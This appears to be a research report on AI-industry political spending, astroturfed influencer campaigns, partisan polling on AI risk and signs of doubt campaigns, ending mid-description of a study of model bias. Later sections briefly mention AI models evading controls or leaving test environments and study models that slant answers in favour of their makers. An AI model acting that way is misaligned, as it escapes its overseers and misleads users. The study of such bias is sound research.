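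Build American AI's role is well established. An employee of the agency SM4 described the campaign to Lorenz. On April 1, an Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers marked one of the campaign's posts as an advertisement without saying who had paid for it. The Insider found that the text had since been edited to mention a partnership with Build American AI. OpenAI and Palantir told *WIRED* that they had not funded the group.

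None of the scripts that reporters have described mentions catastrophic risk, but viewers who come away fearing that China will win have a reason to oppose slowing AI development, even if they think the technology is dangerous. The Global Climate Coalition made a similar argument when it said that the United States should not cut emissions unless developing countries did too.

### "Doomers are dumb"

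In mid-2026, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked Leading the Future's network to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer". "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. It posted generic jokes until October, when Build American AI began campaigning in public, and then turned to AI. "Jonathan Doomer" started posting about AI on the same day as the first account, and its operator claimed to be a man who had quit his job to warn the world.

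The second account matters more because it presented its posts as the views of people who worry about AI. According to Obsolete, it posted an image of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In another post, the account boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language from AI critics for the attack. If the same network was behind the account, it was producing the kind of language it condemned.

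The matching dates suggest that Leading the Future may have funded the posts, and the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that the accounts' content was spread almost exclusively by people close to the network, including Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. But people share jokes that suit them without knowing who wrote them, and one person running both accounts for fun could have changed their subject on the same day. The newsletter's headline says that Leading the Future funded the posts, which the dates and shares can't prove. Leading the Future's statement about a vendor doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerned the news site and not these accounts.

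Fake accounts have worked against the AI industry too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a network of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons blaming data centers for rising American electricity bills. Some of the cartoons were based on accurate news reports. OpenAI has an interest in presenting opposition to data centers as foreign propaganda, but it did not exaggerate the campaign's success. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* notes that OpenAI gave the campaign the lowest rating on a standard impact scale and found that most of the posts on X got little or no response.

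### More than 80 influencers

The largest network of paid posts came to light on November 16, 2026, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified over 80 influencers on X. A marketing company called Urban Legend had probably paid them to promote articles about AI. The posts had been appearing for more than a year in at least two dozen campaigns, and most were not disclosed as advertising.

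The evidence comes from the links in the posts. Each link sent readers through a tracking address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, before they reached the article. Urban Legend had used the same address in earlier campaigns, and many of the final links listed the company as the visitor's source. An old version of its software contained a contract that promised creators a fee for each click, sign-up or donation. Together, these findings make it very likely that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they do not prove that every influencer was paid for every post, and they provide little evidence of who hired Urban Legend. The company declined to comment.

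One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to the White House AI adviser David Sacks. Several helped the chipmaker Nvidia, for example by defending its sales to China.

Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", but the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. A network funded by OpenAI's president seems to have little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI. More likely, Urban Legend had several clients with different aims, as it does on other subjects. The finding is therefore good evidence of undisclosed paid advocacy about AI, but not of a single campaign against safety warnings.

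There had been similar reports during the earlier dispute over chip exports. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, noticed suspiciously similar posts in January from more than a dozen conservative influencers, all opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. In November, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described thousands of posts that supported Nvidia and its then chief executive and opposed export controls. It traced the posts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed.

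### The money on the other side

Supporters of stricter rules built their own network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future launched. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future had raised $125 million.

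Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans, and Public First has a third that supports both parties. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on election filings, that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

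Like Build American AI, Public First Action does not have to disclose its other donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its own gifts may not be spent on elections. That condition has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and leave more of the other donors' money for campaigns. Transformer also criticized Public First Action for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only known donor was a technology company then worth $380 billion.

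Neither side has been open with voters about its focus on AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found many that did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for resisting Trump's movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's super PACs likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump.

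Another group like Public First is the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers. It wants strict safety rules and protection for workers. It had less than $400,000 in mid-2026 but later spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, who both lost.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Public First Action's $80 million is less than a tenth of that. Sacks may have been counting other giving, such as grants for safety research, but those grants do not pay for propaganda. He was right that organized money supports the warnings, but nothing in the record of these groups suggests that their donors privately think the danger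 is smaller than they claim.

### What the networks spent on the 2026 elections

News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the congressional elections of November 2026. Most of these totals are compatible because they count different things. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts from AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit counts what the two networks spent. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker of spending on House and Senate seats, while *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also includes the cryptocurrency industry.

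| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million and $80 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and by Public First Action | Scripps News |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from large AI donors to both camps by late September | Campaign Legal Center |
| At least $54 million and over $63 million | Spending on the elections by Leading the Future and by Public First | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
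| $50.7 million | Spending by both networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |

White puts the cryptocurrency share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, in agreement with Stan's figure. The networks' own spending adds up to at least $117 million. This total is probably higher for two reasons. It includes state elections, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida, and it relies on Public First's own figure, which may include work that a tracker of super PACs leaves out. None of these totals appears to include the $65 million that Meta set aside for its own groups, which work on state elections.

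On these figures, the side that wanted stricter rules raised less than the industry but spent more. Many accounts of the election described a rich industry overwhelming its critics, which was accurate only for fundraising.

The money is also hard to follow after it leaves the super PACs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, says Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to questions about it.

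### The Bores primary

Two-fifths of what the networks spent in the primaries went to a single race, Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* gives an earlier count of $5.7 million in negative advertising.

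Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Because of Lasher's position, and because Bores's supporters had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, the result is weak evidence about the power of money or what voters thought of the law. Leading the Future could still claim to have shown legislators what may happen to someone who regulates AI.

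The network won, but its spending also hurt it. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October, Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. That month, Altman also said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

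### November

Leading the Future became much more careful after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates who were almost certain to win. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general election races by late October.

This makes the networks' success rates misleading. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85 percent), as did ten of Public First's 17 (59 percent). According to White, the cryptocurrency industry also used safe seats to reward allies and improve its record. Leading the Future took one large risk in the general election, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Reports put the spending on Graham at over $2 million, $4.1 million or $4.8 million.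 The lowest figure, from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, covers only the network's Republican super PAC, while the highest, from Stan, covers two super PACs.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The winning candidates it had backed included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night and that most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network had supported them. Voters' unease about AI and data centers may have contributed, but a national swing of that size would have defeated many of these candidates anyway.

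Winning candidates did not always adopt their sponsors' views. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it had helped in Florida, endorsed state regulation. The network may still get what it wants from Congress, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

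### What the campaigns were against

Very little of this activity disputed the evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The table sorts the main episodes by target and by the strength of the evidence linking each to a sponsor.

| Episode | Main target | Link to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's election spending | State AI laws and politicians who support them | Documented in election filings |
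| "Grassroots" list | State AI laws | Documented in advertising records |
| Videos about China | Chinese AI | Documented by the agency and by an advertising label |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | Organizations that criticized OpenAI | Documented; the motive is disputed |
| The Wire by Acutus | State laws, Anthropic and AI critics, among many other subjects | Leading the Future says a vendor used it without permission |
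| "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer" | People who warn about AI | Inferred |
| Urban Legend's influencers | OpenAI, Anthropic, chip controls and "doomers" | One post names Build American AI; the other clients are inferred |

Most of the money went to ordinary lobbying. Build American AI openly opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state laws. Someone who takes AI risk seriously could agree, since one federal law may be easier to enforce than fifty different state laws. The advertisements against Bores hurt a man who had acted on warnings about AI risk, but a super PAC with named donors paid for them, and his allies had more money to spend on a response. The disputes over chips and data centers are mainly about trade, security and electricity bills.

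The episodes that did concern catastrophic risk were attacks on the people who warn of it. The news site targeted Sherman's livelihood, one of the anonymous accounts ridiculed "doomers", and the other portrayed them as violent. These episodes also cost the least and had the weakest links to a sponsor, and the news site, at least, reached almost nobody. Climate think tanks turned to such attacks only after years of disputing the science. Leading the Future and its allies have not needed to start by disputing the risk, because a legislator can vote against a safety law without deciding who is right about it.

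None of the sponsors covered here hired scientists to argue that AI is safe, set up a rival to an official scientific review, or paid for a petition of dissenting experts. The closest thing to manufactured doubt is the Urban Legend articles against "AI doomers", and nobody has established who paid for them or whether the sponsor believed their claims.

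## The partisan gap on AI risk so far

In the Gallup polls on climate change, Democrats were more convinced than Republicans from the first year, and the gap widened. On AI, by contrast, Republicans were the more worried party until 2024, and Democrats had overtaken them by 2026.

### The polls that go back several years

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026). Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It counts independents with the party they lean toward. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, with a Democratic lead counted as positive:

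| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so the gap hardly changed. Over the next three years, concern rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten among Republicans. Most of that change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

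Someone who worries only about losing a job to AI can give the same answer to Pew's question as someone who worries about extinction, and the partisan gap on jobs reversed in much the same way. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats did.

The polling company YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race". In a survey of 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17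 points above them, almost entirely because liberals became more worried.

That question is loosely worded, because a person can be concerned about extinction either because it seems likely or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. The comparison also has only two dates, so it can't show when liberals changed their minds.

Polls from the months in between had conflicting results. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans about 16 worries about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern. Around March 2026, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. A poll of 1,004 registered voters at about the same time found more concern among Republicans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our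 lives* reports that 58 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters.

The idea of machines ruling people may trouble religious conservatives more than a question about extinction does. Spirituality was one of only two traits that noticeably predicted concern in Clearer Thinking's study, though its effect was very modest. But subgroups in a poll of 1,000 people have wide margins of error, so the Republican lead may be smaller than it looks.

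### September 2026

Most of the recent polls date from September 2026, when AI researchers' warnings about extinction were in the headlines and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for slower development.

Politico's poll is the most detailed on extinction. Public First, a London research firm (not the American political network of the same name), questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers by 2024 presidential vote. Seventeen percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters saw a significant risk. Adding those who saw a moderate risk brings the totals to 72 percent of Harris voters and 61 percent of Trump voters. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* saw little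 difference between Republicans and Democrats in this poll, and The Blaze also stressed how closely they agreed. Their description fits the most alarmed answer better than the others.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing "too fast". But about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that most Republicans and most Democrats agreed. A few days after Politico's poll, the *Economist* and YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29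 percent of Republicans answered "very serious".

| Poll, all 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% | +11 |
| Politico, September | Pause development | 58% | 44% | +14 |
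| YouGov, September | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| *Economist* and YouGov, September | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Politico's figures are for Harris and Trump voters, while YouGov's 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives. The gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than the gap between parties, because it leaves out moderates.

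The size of the gap also depends on which answers count as worried. In Politico's poll, the same question gives a gap of either 0 or 11 points. Pew's question has a middle option that 40 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats chose, and some of those people may be very concerned but also excited. Poll dates matter too, because Pew finished its survey before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the warnings in September.

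The polls also measure different things. Support for pausing AI development depends on the drawbacks people see in a pause, as well as on whether they think AI could destroy humanity. Republicans who accept the danger can still oppose a pause because they care more about growth or staying ahead of China. This probably explains part of the 14-point gap on pausing, although that gap is only slightly wider than the 11-point gap on the risk itself.

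Democrats now appear more worried about AI than Republicans on most measures, by roughly 10 to 20 points on questions about catastrophe or speed. In Gallup's climate polls, the partisan gap was 11 points in 2001 and 41 in 2010.

### The November election

Exit polls had more questions about data centers than about catastrophe. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on interviews with thousands of voters. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of them, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans didn't want a local data center either. Most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and opposition to data centers was strongest among them. Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that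 more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

A later poll suggests that Democrats gained from the issue. Hart Research found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (November 25, 2026). The advocacy group Climate Power sponsored the poll and had an interest in that result.

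Voters had not settled on which party they trusted on AI in general. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed a significant edge for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party.

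### What could have moved the parties apart

The change of president fits the timing best. Republicans were more worried while Joe Biden was in office, and Democrats overtook them after Donald Trump returned in January 2025. The largest one-year change in Pew's series, ten points, came between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, and both parties contributed equally. People may trust a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Democrats and independents mostly doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, while Republicans were divided.

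Distrust of Trump's government can't be the whole explanation. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect various parts of life over ten years. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to expect harm to government effectiveness, but also 14 points more likely to expect harm to films, music and other arts, which have little to do with the president. Republican concern had also begun to fall by 2024, before Trump returned. His opposition to a slowdown in September 2026 came too late to affect Pew's June survey, though it could have widened the gaps in the September polls.

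Warnings from company leaders could explain why liberals became more worried about extinction. But conservatives could hear them too, so the warnings would widen the gap only if liberals paid more attention to them or believed them more. The warnings and Trump's rejection of a slowdown came within weeks of each other, so a single poll can't separate their effects.

Data centers plausibly explain some of the change in general attitudes. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an AP poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans. But about 60 percent of voters, regardless of party, wanted limits on new data centers. Disliking data centers is also not an obvious reason to think AI will end the human race. Talking Points Memo treats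 the two as separate kinds of opposition, which seems right.

Competition with China mostly affects what people want done about AI. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call that competition highly important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead. Many of them evidently fear AI too.

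### Why the polls can't credit the campaigns

Leading the Future, the industry's main political network, launched in August 2025, two months after Pew conducted its 2025 survey. prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's text, describes the parties as nearly identical by the time of that survey. The gap had moved 15 points from its 2021 level by then and 21 points by 2026, so about 70 percent of the change came before the network existed. The network therefore can't have caused the earlier change, but other industry efforts could have contributed, since companies were already lobbying against regulation.

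Most of the change after the launch was also among Democrats, whose concern rose by five points between June 2025 and June 2026, while concern among Republicans fell by one. A campaign that reassured Republicans should have produced a clear fall among them. Worry about extinction also hardly changed among conservatives in YouGov's polling, at 45 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026. The paid videos about China fit this pattern even less well, because the agencies reportedly wanted left-of-center influencers, whose followers presumably include many of the people who became more worried.

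The campaigns may still have had an effect. Without them, Republicans might have become more worried along with Democrats, as they did in 2023. News of rich donors fighting AI laws could also have alarmed Democrats, or advertising by the networks that want stricter rules could have persuaded them. Each explanation would produce roughly the gap that Pew found, so the national polls can't distinguish between them. Some of the change may also come from people who switched parties and kept their opinions.

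### A study that could measure the effect

An experiment could do better if a campaign or an advertising platform cooperated. Platforms can randomly choose which users are shown an advertisement and which are not. Researchers could survey people in both groups before the campaign, a few days after it and again some months later, asking the same questions about extinction, speed and regulation each time. The advertisement's effect on the partisan gap would be the difference between its effects on the two parties' supporters.

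If the advertisement lowered worry by one point among Democrats and four among Republicans, the gap would widen by three points. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5 percent significance level would require about 8,700 people in each of four groups (each party, with and without the advertisement), or nearly 35,000 in total. This assumes shares near 50 percent, which make the standard error of the difference about 1 ÷ √n for groups of n people. None of the party comparisons in the 2026 polls comes from a study of this kind.

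Such an experiment would still miss any effect that reached voters through politicians, which was probably the more important route on climate. To study that route, researchers could compare how legislators' statements about AI changed after a network supported or attacked them with how the statements of similar legislators it left alone changed over the same period. This comparison would be less reliable than an experiment, because super PACs often choose candidates who already agree with them.

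## Warning signs of a doubt campaign against AI risk

A counter-campaign is an organized, funded effort to discredit a warning or the people who give it. Polls show its effects late, if at all, so spotting one early requires watching what sponsors and messengers do. Several lists of warning signs already exist, drawn from other industries.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Disinformation Playbook* (2017) lists five tactics: funding fake studies, intimidating scientists, manufacturing doubt, buying credibility and manipulating government policy. The Union is an advocacy group, but it acknowledges that most companies don't use these tactics.

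In 2021 the environmental health researchers Rebecca Goldberg and Laura Vandenberg compiled a longer catalogue of 28 tactics used by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the herbicide maker Syngenta and the Marshall Institute. All five had attacked the design of studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. Goldberg and Vandenberg regard these shared tactics as the best evidence of manufactured doubt. But they studied only groups they already considered guilty. Honest trade associations and environmental groups also criticize studies, recruit professors and lobby, so those tactics don't distinguish honest groups from dishonest ones. Goldberg and Vandenberg partly accept this point, warning that some tactics have legitimate uses and that the 28 should not carry equal weight.

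The FLICC scheme classifies misleading arguments rather than sponsors' conduct. The letters stand for fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. *A history of FLICC* (Cook, 2020; Cranky Uncle) traces the five techniques to a 2007 blog post by Mark Hoofnagle and describes how Cook turned them into an acronym for a young climate activists' workshop in 2013. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) explains that someone who learns to recognize a technique in one subject can then spot it in others. Applying the scheme to AI takes some care, because Skeptical Science defines fake experts as non-experts or rare dissenters who confuse the public about an expert consensus. AI researchers have no consensus on catastrophic risk, so a computer scientist who doubts that risk is not a fake expert.

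The first nine signs in the table come from these lists and from the climate record. The last has no counterpart in climate.

| Sign | What to measure | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements differ | Share of internal and of public texts that acknowledge the same danger | Court exhibits, subpoenaed files, whistleblowers |
| Hidden funding | Share of paid messages whose audience can't see who paid | Election filings, tax returns, advertising archives, tracking links |
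| Same wording in "independent" outlets | Near-identical passages, compared with a baseline of unconnected outlets | Articles and social media posts |
| Claims that survive refutation | Repetitions after the speaker has seen a correction | Dated publications and speeches |
| Demands for impossible proof | Whether anyone could get the proof before the harm, and whether the speaker supports rules for collecting it | Testimony, lobbying records, public comments on rules |
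| Attacks on persons | Share of claims about motives or character | The sponsor's publications and paid posts |
| A few experts reused | Number of unrelated subjects on which the same people dispute the majority | Witness lists, think tank staff pages |
| Sponsor control over research | Who approves the design, sees the data first and can stop publication | Contracts, journal disclosures |
| Messages aimed at one party | Spending per party, and differences in what each party hears about the danger | Advertising archives, instructions to influencers |
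| AI products that favor their makers | How favorably a model discusses its own maker, compared with other companies | Tests that outsiders can run |

### Company secrets and hidden sponsors

Researchers could look for the kind of gap between internal and public statements that Exxon's files revealed. They could take one test in which a model evaded its controls and count how many internal reports and how many public statements acknowledged the failure. A difference might be innocent, because engineers often record early alarms that turn out to be mistaken, and a careful company checks before it publishes. As of late 2026, the evidence for such a gap is thin, since no published documents confirm Jacob Coxon's account that executives are more afraid in private than in public.

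The lack of documents isn't very reassuring either. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who report design problems by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the message to a jury. A company that follows this advice may have fewer files that could contradict its statements. It can also avoid collecting the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave Congress internal papers to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said that the company had deleted evidence, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

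Hidden funding is the best-documented sign so far. The evidence comes from Build American AI's paid influencers and Urban Legend's undisclosed advertising, though few of those messages disputed catastrophic risk. Concealment can also be innocent, since donors may fear harassment and influencers may forget to label an ad.

When university researchers don't disclose industry funding, the usual cause may be habit. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its open awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of concealment, because one counts people and the other counts papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't suspect deliberate deceit. They found researchers who disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests in the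 same paper, which someone trying to hide the money wouldn't do.

A sponsor can control research even when everyone knows it is paying. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disinformation Playbook* says that industry-funded studies as a group are more likely to favor the industry, though a particular study may be unbiased. The terms of the arrangement matter more than the payment. In the joint study of the 2020 election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Readers of the first papers did not know that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. Meta may have been trying to protect an election, but the measures changed what the researchers were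 studying.

AI companies have similar power because they control access to their unreleased models. But there is no evidence that OpenAI controlled the conclusions its invited investigators reached about the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the messages spread

Similar wording can appear without a doubt campaign. Reporters copy press releases, allies share talking points openly, and two writers who give a chatbot the same request may get similar sentences. Posts are more suspicious when they match more closely than those of unconnected writers on the same subject, especially if they appear within hours of each other. The matching posts that Tyler Johnston noticed in January 2026 fit this description, but they opposed a bill on chip exports and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

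One warning sign is that people keep repeating a claim after it has been refuted. This was easy to find in Fred Singer's writing on ozone because he made specific statements that other scientists could check. Forecasts about superintelligence are harder to use, since nobody can refute one before its date has passed, so claims about existing systems would work better. A company would show this sign if it kept saying its agents never leave their test environment after one had done so, unless it had good reason to think the report was wrong. The known campaigns of 2025 and 2026 hardly relied on factual claims about catastrophic risk, so there is little to track yet.

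Demands for proof are common, and many are reasonable. S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues quote him with approval, but he went too far, because a legislator who wants evidence before banning a product may be doing her job. A better test is what evidence would be enough and whether anybody could collect it in time. If people will accept only an actual catastrophe as proof that AI can cause one, any rule will come too late to prevent it.

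Written comments on proposed federal rules are one place to see how people who ask for evidence use it themselves. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did.

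Tran and colleagues think these results conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and suggest that the calls may be a delaying tactic. Their data can't establish this, because they put all businesses in one group and the companies that demand evidence may not be the ones that cite little. A company describing its own product also may not need a citation. The researchers also looked for information capture, in which an industry gains control of a regulator by supplying large amounts of technical material, but found little support for it in the comments alone. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work at similar rates.

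Lobbying records are more revealing. Leading the Future opposed state disclosure laws, which would have produced evidence, and said it wanted one national standard instead. Congress could test this claim by proposing a national standard with equally strong disclosure rules and seeing whether Leading the Future supports it.

Personal attacks appeared in 2026, in the article about John Sherman's business and the "Doomers are dumb" account. A program like the one that sorted half a million climate claims could measure how common such attacks become. It would need to separate insults from legitimate reporting, because readers are entitled to know if a witness owns shares in an AI company or works for a group that wants AI development stopped.

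One warning sign would be the same few experts disputing the evidence on several unrelated subjects, as Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer did. This pattern is not visible yet, and the best-known skeptics of catastrophic AI risk work on the subject they are disputing. If it did appear, it would need a closer look, since a statistician can have something useful to say on several subjects, and broadcasters like to invite back people who speak well.

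Known campaigns have targeted voters by party, but taken together they have aimed at both parties. Every election campaign targets people it thinks it can persuade. A sponsor that spent years telling one party's voters that the danger was invented would be more worrying, but no known sponsor has done that.

### AI products that defend their makers

Mobil had to buy newspaper space to present its view of climate science to readers. An AI company makes a product that many people now ask for information, including about the company itself. A small bias in that product would recur in millions of conversations, and no single user could detect it.

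In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models for such a bias, three from each of seven companies. They collected news stories from April 2024 to April 2026 that appeared in the *New York Times* or were popular on the technology forum Hacker News, and used a Google model to help pick the most controversial and damaging ones. They then added stories that experts suggested and some about the two Chinese companies, which had received little coverage, for a total of 206. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the test.

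The models responded to 25 prompts about the stories. One was just a request for a summary. In another, a customer was considering a boycott of the company, and in a third, an employee was wondering whether to quit. Other AI models then rated how favorable each answer was to the company from 1 to 5, without information about which model had written it.

A simple average would be misleading, because some stories are worse than others and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore estimated these differences separately:

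rating = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × s + error

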